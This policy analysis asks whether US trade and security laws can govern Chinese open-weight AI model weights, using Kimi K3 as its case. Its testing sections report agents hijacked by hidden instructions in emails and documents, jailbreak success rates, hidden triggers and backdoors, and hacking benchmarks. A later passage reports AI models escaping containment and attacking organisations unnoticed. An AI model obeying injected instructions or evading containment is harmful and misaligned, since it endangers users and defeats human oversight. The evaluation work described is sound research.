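# Can laws made for apps and telecom equipment govern AI model weights?

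## Model weights and the laws written for apps and network equipment

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the working model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights as a file. Their models are called open-weight models, which "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure" (Microsoft, 2026).

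The US government can keep distrusted foreign technology out and sensitive American technology in by requiring export licences, blacklisting companies, prohibiting dealings with foreign suppliers, banning apps, blocking takeovers, refusing to buy certain products and imposing sanctions. Congress and federal agencies wrote the laws behind these powers mostly for physical goods, companies and online services. Since 2025 officials have considered using some of these laws against Chinese AI models. The options included a sanctions listing for Chinese AI laboratories and legal liability for American companies that host their models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios. In July 2026, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently weighing its own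 export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The two chairmen compared Chinese models with telephone equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove that equipment from American networks. The chairmen expect models to be harder to deal with because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. The strength of the comparison depends on what a weight file is and how people use it.

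### What is in the file

To run a language model, software converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next token, or fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, the developer runs the model on up to trillions of tokens and gradually adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The weights therefore largely determine what the model can do and how it tends to behave.

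The size of a model's file depends on its number of weights, also called parameters. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 billion bytes. *Open-weight AI models*, a programmer's guide, gives a consistent figure of more than 55 gigabytes of memory for a Meta model of that size. Storing each weight less precisely, which engineers call quantisation, shrinks the file. At half a byte per weight, the same model takes up about 15 billion bytes, and Meta's own quantised versions fit in less than 20 gigabytes, small enough for a well-equipped personal computer. But Kimi K3, one of the largest models, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.4 trillion bytes even at half a byte per weight.

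The weights file does nothing until separate software loads and runs it, as the law firm Cooley points out in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies that want to deploy such models. When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, it published both the weights and the code for running them.

Cooley also warns clients that "open weight" does not mean "open source". Open-source software usually comes under one of a few standard licences that let anybody use, change and pass on the code, while developers of open-weight models often write their own licences, with limits on commercial use or redistribution. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected that LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial reuse, according to a researcher's explainer for PBS. Many programmers also think a truly open model must come with its training data, which few developers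 publish.

Licence terms can change from one release to the next. The House Homeland Security Committee found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a model runs just as well for someone who ignores its licence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that studied open weights under a 2023 executive order, noted that use restrictions in AI licences can be hard to enforce. An open-weight model is therefore any model whose weights the public can download and run, whatever its licence permits.

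### Running, hosting and changing a model

Running a model means loading its weights into a computer's memory and computing outputs from inputs. The user can do this on an office computer or one rented from a cloud company. Either way, as NTIA observed, the user does not have to share any data with the developer. Hospitals and banks like this for confidentiality, but it also means the developer cannot see how anyone uses the model.

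Many users never download the weights. They pay a host, a company that loads the weights on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the host text and get a reply. A Chinese developer sees none of the user's text if the host is an American cloud company, but sees all of it if the developer is the host. In that case, the public release of the weights does not protect the user's privacy.

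Anyone with a model's weights can change them. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the original developer neglected. They can also quantise it (store the weights at lower precision), prune it (remove some of the weights) or merge it with other models. All of this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. The same methods can remove a model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing them from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

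A model made from another in these ways is a derivative model. The term also covers a new model trained on an older model's outputs. This practice, called distillation, does not require anyone to transfer the older model's weights.

A case from 2026 shows how quickly several companies can become involved with one model. Hugging Face, which runs a leading website for publishing models, suffered an intrusion and wanted AI help in analysing it. The closed American models its staff tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. Brookings recounts that the staff then turned to a quantised version of GLM-5.2, which the American chipmaker Nvidia had made from the Chinese company Z.ai's original. An American company thus investigated a crime with an American derivative of a Chinese model, and Z.ai did not have to do anything.

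Five parties handle a published model: its developer, the repository that offers the file, the cloud host that sells access, the user who runs it, and the maker of a derivative. One company can have several of these roles at once, as Hugging Face did when it was both repository and user.

### The tools

The table lists the main US legal tools. Several depend on the term "foreign adversary", a government that US rules name as hostile, such as China or Russia.

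| Tool | What lawmakers and officials wanted to stop | What they look at | Who faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Sensitive US goods, software and technology reaching foreigners who might misuse them | Goods leaving | The exporter, and anyone who passes the item on unlawfully |
| Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist under the EAR | US items reaching named foreign parties that officials consider a threat | Goods leaving | The supplier who ships without a licence; the listed party loses supplies |
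| ICTS rules, on information and communications technology and services | Sabotage and spying through technology from a foreign adversary | Goods and services arriving | Whoever breaks an order, above all the foreign supplier and its resellers |
| PAFACA, the 2024 law written for TikTok | A foreign adversary's control of popular apps | Ownership | Companies that distribute or host the app |
| Investment screening by CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Foreign buyers gaining a risky hold over US businesses | Ownership | The foreign buyer, who may have to sell |
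| Procurement bans | Risky products in government systems | Purchasing | The supplier, which loses the customer, and contractors who break the ban |
| Sanctions, mostly under IEEPA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Money and trade reaching a foreign target | Any dealing with the target | The target, and anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with it |

The Entity List restricts what others may send to a listed company. To stop an American from buying something the company makes, the government needs a different tool, such as the ICTS rules.

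Officials therefore tend to use several tools on the same target. President Trump first acted against TikTok in 2020 using both IEEPA and the law behind CFIUS (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The US government used more tools against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker. Federal agencies had to remove its products in 2017, Congress then banned federal use by statute, and the Federal Communications Commission put the company on a list of security threats in 2022. In June 2024, the Commerce Department applied the ICTS rules to Kaspersky's US business and placed three of its companies on the Entity List.

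### Where the law found its hold

Huawei makes radios and switches for telephone networks. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company and sixty-eight affiliates on the Entity List. Within days, the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had to ease the restrictions. Its *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed, for 90 days, the dealings necessary to keep existing networks working, including software updates and patches, and support for Huawei phones already on the market. The Commerce Department (2019) explained that operators relied on Huawei's equipment for critical services and needed time to make other arrangements. Because network equipment needs maintenance, a government that can interrupt that maintenance has power over everyone who depends on the equipment, including its own rural telephone companies.

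Regulators could act against Kaspersky's antivirus software by cutting off its updates, because such software works well only if the maker keeps updating its list of known malware. The software also runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with access to everything on the machine. In its *Final Determination* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that Russia could compel the company to misuse this access, plant malware through updates, or withhold updates from chosen customers. The bureau barred new sales from July 20, 2024 and updates from September 29. It announced that people who kept the software would face no legal penalty but would bear the risk of using it. The ban did not depend on penalizing them, because without updates the software would soon protect them poorly.

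TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, had more than 170 million American users when the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld PAFACA as applied to the app. The law makes it illegal to provide services that "distribute, maintain, or update" the app in the United States unless a sale ends Chinese control. The law does not need to regulate users because they depend on others to get and use the app. They download it from an app store, and servers send them videos in an order chosen by an algorithm that the parent company, ByteDance, develops and maintains in China.

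In all these cases, the maker or some other company stayed involved with the product after the customer had it, and this was much of the reason for concern. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China’s Access to U.S. Data*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives special weight to a maker's ongoing control through updates. He cites a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike that accidentally disrupted computers worldwide in July 2024 and probably cost between $5 billion and $10 billion.

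### What a downloaded file lacks

A user can run a weight file on their own machine without registering with the developer, so the developer has no user profile to hand to a government. The file also has no update channel. When the developer improves the model, it publishes a new file, and the old one keeps working. The old model's knowledge becomes outdated and newer models overtake it, but it does not fail the way an antivirus program does without fresh malware lists. The Chinese government therefore cannot order a malicious update to the file, and a US ban on updates would not weaken it. The remaining risk is whatever the developer put into the model before publication, since a derivative can inherit the original's training and behaviour.

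The ease of copying weights matters as much. Officials can count routers and pay for their removal because each router is one object in one place. Every copy of a weight file is identical to the original and can itself be copied. A repository can delete its own copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral AI bypassed repositories when it released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other and no single party is in control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that such models "cannot be recalled" after release.

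A government can restrict a hosted model through the company that runs it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, an American developer that keeps its weights private, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its newest models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). No company could disable a model this way if its weights were already on thousands of machines.

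Still, downloadable models share some of the features that made the older laws enforceable. Most people get the file from a repository, which resembles an app store. The largest models need servers that few users own, so many people will depend on a cloud host much as TikTok's users depend on its servers. Unlike TikTok's users, though, they can use any host that has the file and the hardware. A business that builds on a model may want the developer's next version, and replacing a model in a finished product can take months.

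The legal question is which of these features remain in a given case, and whom they expose. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council against a ban on Chinese models, asked how a ban would apply to an American company that runs one on local servers, to a model that a US start-up has improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. In each example, the Chinese developer may have done nothing since publishing the weights.

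## Who can be reached once a model has been published

Before choosing a legal tool, an official has to find out who handles the model, where they are, what they hold and whether they still deal with its developer. Kimi K3 is a good example because Moonshot AI released it in two stages and attached an unusual licence. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, and for the next eleven days people could use it only through the company's own service. On July 27 Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, and from then on Americans could get K3 without the company's help. The full package of 2.8 trillion weights is 1.56 terabytes, according to the technology newsletter Interconnected.

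### The developer

Moonshot sets the licence terms and holds everything it has not published, including its training data and its next models. But it is in Beijing, where a US agency cannot easily enforce an order. American pressure on the company therefore depends on its need for advanced chips, foreign customers and investors for a planned stock market listing in Hong Kong.

The US government has concentrated on chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes new rules, issued in November, that restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. American AI companies are also making it harder for Chinese developers to learn from their models. In October, Anthropic said that outsiders had tried to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is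 Taking Action* (2026), its response included preventing users from modifying the conversation history. These steps may slow Moonshot's next model, but they don't affect copies of K3.

Each original model has one developer, and there are few leading Chinese developers. When two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026, the announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples.

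### The repository

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government can give it orders. It stores K3 as 96 files, and it can delete them or close Moonshot's account. It does not need to negotiate a deal with Moonshot to host the model, since a developer can open an account and upload one.

There are only a few large repositories, but they are not all American. Moonshot's description of K3 also links to ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. Another user has also posted a full copy of the files on Hugging Face, with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description attached. An order to remove K3 from Hugging Face would have to cover such copies as well, and it would not affect ModelScope.

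### The cloud host

K3 is too large for most customers to run themselves, so hosts matter more for this model than for a small one. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hosts. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

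Three days later, K3 became available to Microsoft's business customers. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, runs the model, and Microsoft's Foundry platform handles purchasing, billing and customers' identities (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). An official who wanted to know who was using K3 this way could ask either company for records.

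Hosts are the easiest of the five parties for the US government to restrict. They hold a copy of the weights, the hardware to run them, the text that customers send and the records of who paid. The largest hosts are American companies with much to lose from breaking the law, and they are few enough to list. Until K3, though, hosts could offer an open-weight Kimi model without dealing with its developer.

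### The licence clause

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a standard permissive licence, but required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps this rule and adds another for businesses that offer "Model as a Service".

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or a derivative of it, for any commercial purpose. The requirement applies if the company or any of its affiliates lets a third party run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data", and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Because the threshold counts all the group's revenue, Google would exceed it without earning anything from K3, and so would a small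 hosting company that Google controlled.

Most other businesses do not need an agreement. A company of any size may use K3 internally as long as outsiders do not get access to the model or its outputs. Building K3 into a particular feature of a product does not count as running a model service, and neither does simply relaying requests to models on someone else's servers, which seems to be what OpenRouter does. Customers of Moonshot's "certified inference partners" are also exempt.

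In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*. Some smaller cloud platforms had already signed similar agreements. K3 had been on Foundry since July, perhaps because Fireworks, not Microsoft, was hosting it.

The law has much less to act on when someone only downloads a model than when they sign a hosting agreement. A person who downloads the file signs nothing and pays nothing, and Harrell has argued that courts might treat the download as exempt information. A hosting agreement involves paying a named Chinese company. Interconnected argues that sanctions and the ICTS rules, which cover "transactions", would therefore apply more clearly to such an agreement than to a download.

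The agreement would also give investigators a document to demand and payments to trace. If the government prohibited the agreement, a large host would have to stop selling K3 or sell it in breach of the licence.

A deal between Moonshot and the cloud companies could also weaken the privacy that American hosting gives users. Reuters lists data access and the auditing of token usage among the unresolved issues in the talks. TMTPost's *微软、谷歌、亚马逊三大云巨头，现在要给Kimi交模型税了！*, a Chinese commentary on the negotiations, explains why these issues are difficult. Moonshot's share depends on how many tokens customers use, but only the cloud company has that count. Moonshot might also want customers' data to improve its models, which the cloud companies would be reluctant to hand over. If Moonshot got that data, the security argument against hosting K3 would become much stronger.

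An official would have to check these terms again for each release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on November 4, 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a model of the same size as K3 under a separate licence, named after the new model. A host's agreement for K3 therefore may not cover K3.1 Pro, and a host of the newer model may have no contract with Moonshot.

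### The user

Users can be anywhere, and nobody knows how many there are. Those who run Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* themselves have a copy of the weights and do not need to deal with Moonshot or a hosting company. K3's size keeps this group small. Dell offers it for a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, which is far more powerful than an ordinary office computer. Customers of a hosting company have no copy of the weights and lose access if the company withdraws the model.

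Much of the demand comes from low prices. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half by using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi, even as it used more tokens.

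Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek* cites a CNBC analysis of July 7, which found that Chinese models received 46.4% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and American models received 35.7%. This is a poor measure of Chinese models' share of all American use, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for models. Its figures also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run Chinese models on their own machines.

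The House Homeland Security Committee likewise found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. Its investigation depended on companies whose use had come to light, and its staff obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Congress can question an American company it knows is using a Chinese model, but it may never learn of a company that runs one quietly on its own servers.

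### The maker of a derivative

Anysphere also made a derivative, building its Composer 2 model from a version of Kimi, according to a CNBC report reposted on Slashdot. At the time of the report in July, SpaceX was due to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. A derivative maker like this is easy to find and has plenty to lose.

Most others are harder to deal with, if only because there are so many. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Hugging Face listed more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Their makers may be companies, universities or individuals in any country. Each has a changed copy of the weights and can publish it without asking Alibaba. The figure covers only derivatives posted on Hugging Face, so it misses those that companies keep private.

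The K3 licence extends to derivatives, so a large host that fine-tuned K3 and sold access to the result would still need an agreement with Moonshot. Because of the display rule, the public could also learn where a product's model came from, but only if the product were large enough for the rule to apply and its maker obeyed the licence.

### The dispute in Washington

Officials had considered pressing several of these parties before K3 appeared. In 2025 they considered blacklisting, liability for hosts, and a security advisory to discourage users, but shelved these plans after objections inside the administration about the effect on the market. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but in June 2026 the administration again held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek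 and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

K3 revived the argument. On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its sources also said that procurement rules, the threat of the Entity List and public pressure might persuade American companies to drop the models without a formal ban. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, objected that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

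Two days later Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, but published no evidence. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had become public on July 1, fifteen days before K3's launch. That leaves little time to collect outputs and train on them, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had probably played no part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems, and he raised the possibility of sanctions, Tom's Hardware reported. Moonshot denied that distillation accounted for K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture.

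By July 24 the administration had narrowed its position. Kratsios defended open models and described legitimate distillation as vital to them, but condemned covert distillation on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) concluded that the White House wanted to preserve open AI development and take a hard line on China. The distinction matters because a rule against open weights would also affect American developers, while a penalty for theft would fall first on Moonshot.

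On the same day, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies had signed by August 2, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter on Microsoft's site argues that the government should address unlawful extraction from closed models through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and not restrict distillation in general. Some signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. A month later, Microsoft and Amazon were negotiating to sell K3, and Nvidia makes the chips that hosts use to run such models.

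Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with K3, did not sign. It opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wanted policies to stop companies in "an authoritarian state" from distilling American models. It also proposed safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* endorses the testing but criticises the focus on Chinese distillation, because officials could ban Anthropic's rivals on unproven allegations. The article suggests that companies take complaints of theft to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. That would probably not work for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's power over imports covers physical articles and not electronic transmissions of data.

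Senator Tom Cotton argued for restrictions in a July 29 letter to the Commerce Department, urging it to guard against deeper dependence on Chinese models and warning that audits offer only limited assurance against hidden backdoors. But the administration's next major AI policy was a framework for cooperation with developers before they release powerful models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text explicitly ruled out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

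There was no agreement on a general ban by the autumn. In mid-October, Zhou found that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over the distillation allegations. The administration's November rules dealt with developers' access to chips. Later that month, the House Homeland Security Committee recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models companies were running and penalizing illicit extraction. At the start of December 2026, no federal rule generally prohibited private American companies from downloading, running or hosting Kimi K3.

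## Proving that a weight file is a security risk

Any federal rule against a Chinese model would need evidence. The ICTS rules, for example, require the Commerce Department to find an undue or unacceptable risk, and a company that loses business over such a finding can ask a court to review it. Much of the evidence against TikTok and Kaspersky, such as the data TikTok collected and the updates Kaspersky sent out, has no counterpart when a model runs on the user's own machine.

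| Risk | On the developer's service | On an American host | On the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sees the user's text | Yes | Only if the host shares it | No |
| Developer switches the model off | Yes | No | No |
| Developer slips in a hostile update | Yes | Only if the host installs a new version | Only if the user installs a new version |
| Hidden behaviour, insecure code, political slant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
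| Weak refusals | Yes, unless the developer adds filters | Yes, unless the host adds filters | Yes, and the user can remove what refusals there are |
| Dangerous capability | Yes, but the developer can cut off a customer | Yes, but the host can cut off a customer | Yes, and nobody can cut off the user |

The files that come with the weights can also be dangerous. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) mentions a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular program for loading models, that could let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's computer. Security teams know how to look for that kind of problem, but the risks in the last three rows of the table are harder to measure.

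### Hijacking and refusals

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, of which only gpt-oss has open weights.

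In one test, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents in a simulated environment. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and documents it reads as it works. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away the user's login details. A self-hosted model can therefore still leak data, though to an attacker rather than to its developer.

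CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests and the American models to 8%.

As TechRepublic points out, these results apply only to the DeepSeek versions CAISI tested. A later Chinese model did much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the results apply to the file, not Z.ai's online service. The testers gave the attacker four goals, hid the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents, and picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer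 than the closed American ones.

The difference between DeepSeek and Z.ai suggests that resistance to hijacking depends more on a developer's training methods than on its nationality. CAISI describes hijacking as a growing risk for AI agents generally.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI wrote that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, when the request did not sound malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American models.

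Part of that gap comes from the design of the test. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as someone hosting them alone would. This is a realistic comparison of what users get, but it cannot separate the effect of Chinese training from the effect of open weights. CAISI also did not test versions with the refusals removed, so it regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. The same would be true of an American open-weight model, so weak refusals are a poor reason to restrict only Chinese ones.

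### Political slant and insecure code

Political slant is the result most clearly connected with China. In the 2025 tests, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI later asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a larger set of questions in four languages and found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that uses the model in English would see little of this slant. It is also hard to see how a slanted answer about Taiwan endangers a company that uses the model to sort support tickets.

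The American security firm CrowdStrike looked for a more practical harm in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the original DeepSeek-R1 weights themselves, without DeepSeek's app or API. They gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with one line of irrelevant background, such as who the code was for and where that customer was based. They used 121 versions of this line and sent each combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model graded the security of the code. In a human check of 85 answers, the grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

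Without any trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the background line said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The increase is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. R1 gave 250 answers to each version of the background line, so 27.2% is 68 answers. With 121 versions, a gap of that size could appear somewhere by chance. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure.

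CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not intend this. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected its work on unrelated tasks. The firm warns that any language model could have similar biases with its own triggers. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the study alongside Grok, an American model.

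CrowdStrike also found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. That model started from American weights, so a rule based only on where the original weights came from would not cover it.

### Searching for planted behaviour

CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, which helped it find the triggers. Someone who deliberately planted a harmful behaviour would probably pick a trigger that no tester would think to try, and the model could pass every ordinary test. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

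Having a model's weights helps a reviewer less than having a program's source code. A reviewer can read source code line by line, but a model is billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only some of what they do. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a certain cue appeared, and the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. In a 2025 exercise, four teams examined a model that Anthropic had trained to have a concealed objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts did not.

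Someone inspecting Kimi K3 would be between those two positions, with the weights but not the training data. That is still more than an outsider has with a closed American model. CrowdStrike, for example, found that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Because CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, it could read the model's reasoning, where R1 often planned a full answer before refusing, and could conclude that the refusals came from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

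Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported finding a behaviour that a Chinese developer had planted. A government that wanted to act on the risk of planted behaviour would have to argue from what Beijing could have ordered before the weights were published. It would also have to explain why inspection could not settle whether such a behaviour exists, without claiming that a failure to find one is suspicious.

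### Dangerous capability

Testers get more reliable evidence when they measure what a model can do. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

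The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and K3 ran through only a few tests. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

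The American models did better partly because the institutes had switched off the filters that ordinary customers face. So the danger in K3 is that nobody can put filters back on a copy or close a user's account, not that it is more capable than American models. This applies to open weights from any country.

The gap is also closing. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. According to the House committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also pointed to break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in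 which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool that relied on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are evidence of real harm, but defenders benefit from such models too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 against its own intruder.

Chinese developers have started to respond. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept the model's general coding skills. This is harder to undo because deleting a model's refusals does not restore an ability it never learned, although further training might teach it.

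### Testing as a condition of market access

If most of these risks are not specific to China, one answer is to test every capable model and bar those that fail from the American market. An article in Just Security proposes this for both open and closed models. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. Testing would continue after release, and a model that later failed could lose access to the market.

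The case for including American models is strong. The Hugging Face intrusion came from an OpenAI model that had got past its containment controls during testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had reached the open internet and attacked three organisations, and neither company noticed at the time.

Supporters of testing disagree about who should do it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a government-supervised industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors. Anthropic also favours testing, but would leave lower-risk open models available. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committee recommended systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

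Developers' own results are not an adequate substitute. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) used benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of them not public, and put the gap at about eight months.

CAISI's independence could become an issue in court. When it published the 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese developer's lawyers would surely quote that. But CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese models, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and V4 Pro's lower cost on five of seven benchmarks. Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might ultimately be best.

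China might refuse to submit its models, though Just Security points out that Beijing already requires developers, foreign or domestic, to pass its own content review before offering a model to the Chinese public. Refusal would matter less for open weights, because testers can download the file, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then everyone else can download it too. Testing a model before its weights are published requires the developer's cooperation or a period like the eleven days when K3 was available only as a service.

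*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, supports building up the evidence but argues that this is not enough. It calls for the United States to act directly against Chinese AI developers, which it accuses of smuggling chips and distilling American models. Safety tests of a finished weight file would not resolve these accusations, because they concern how the model was built.

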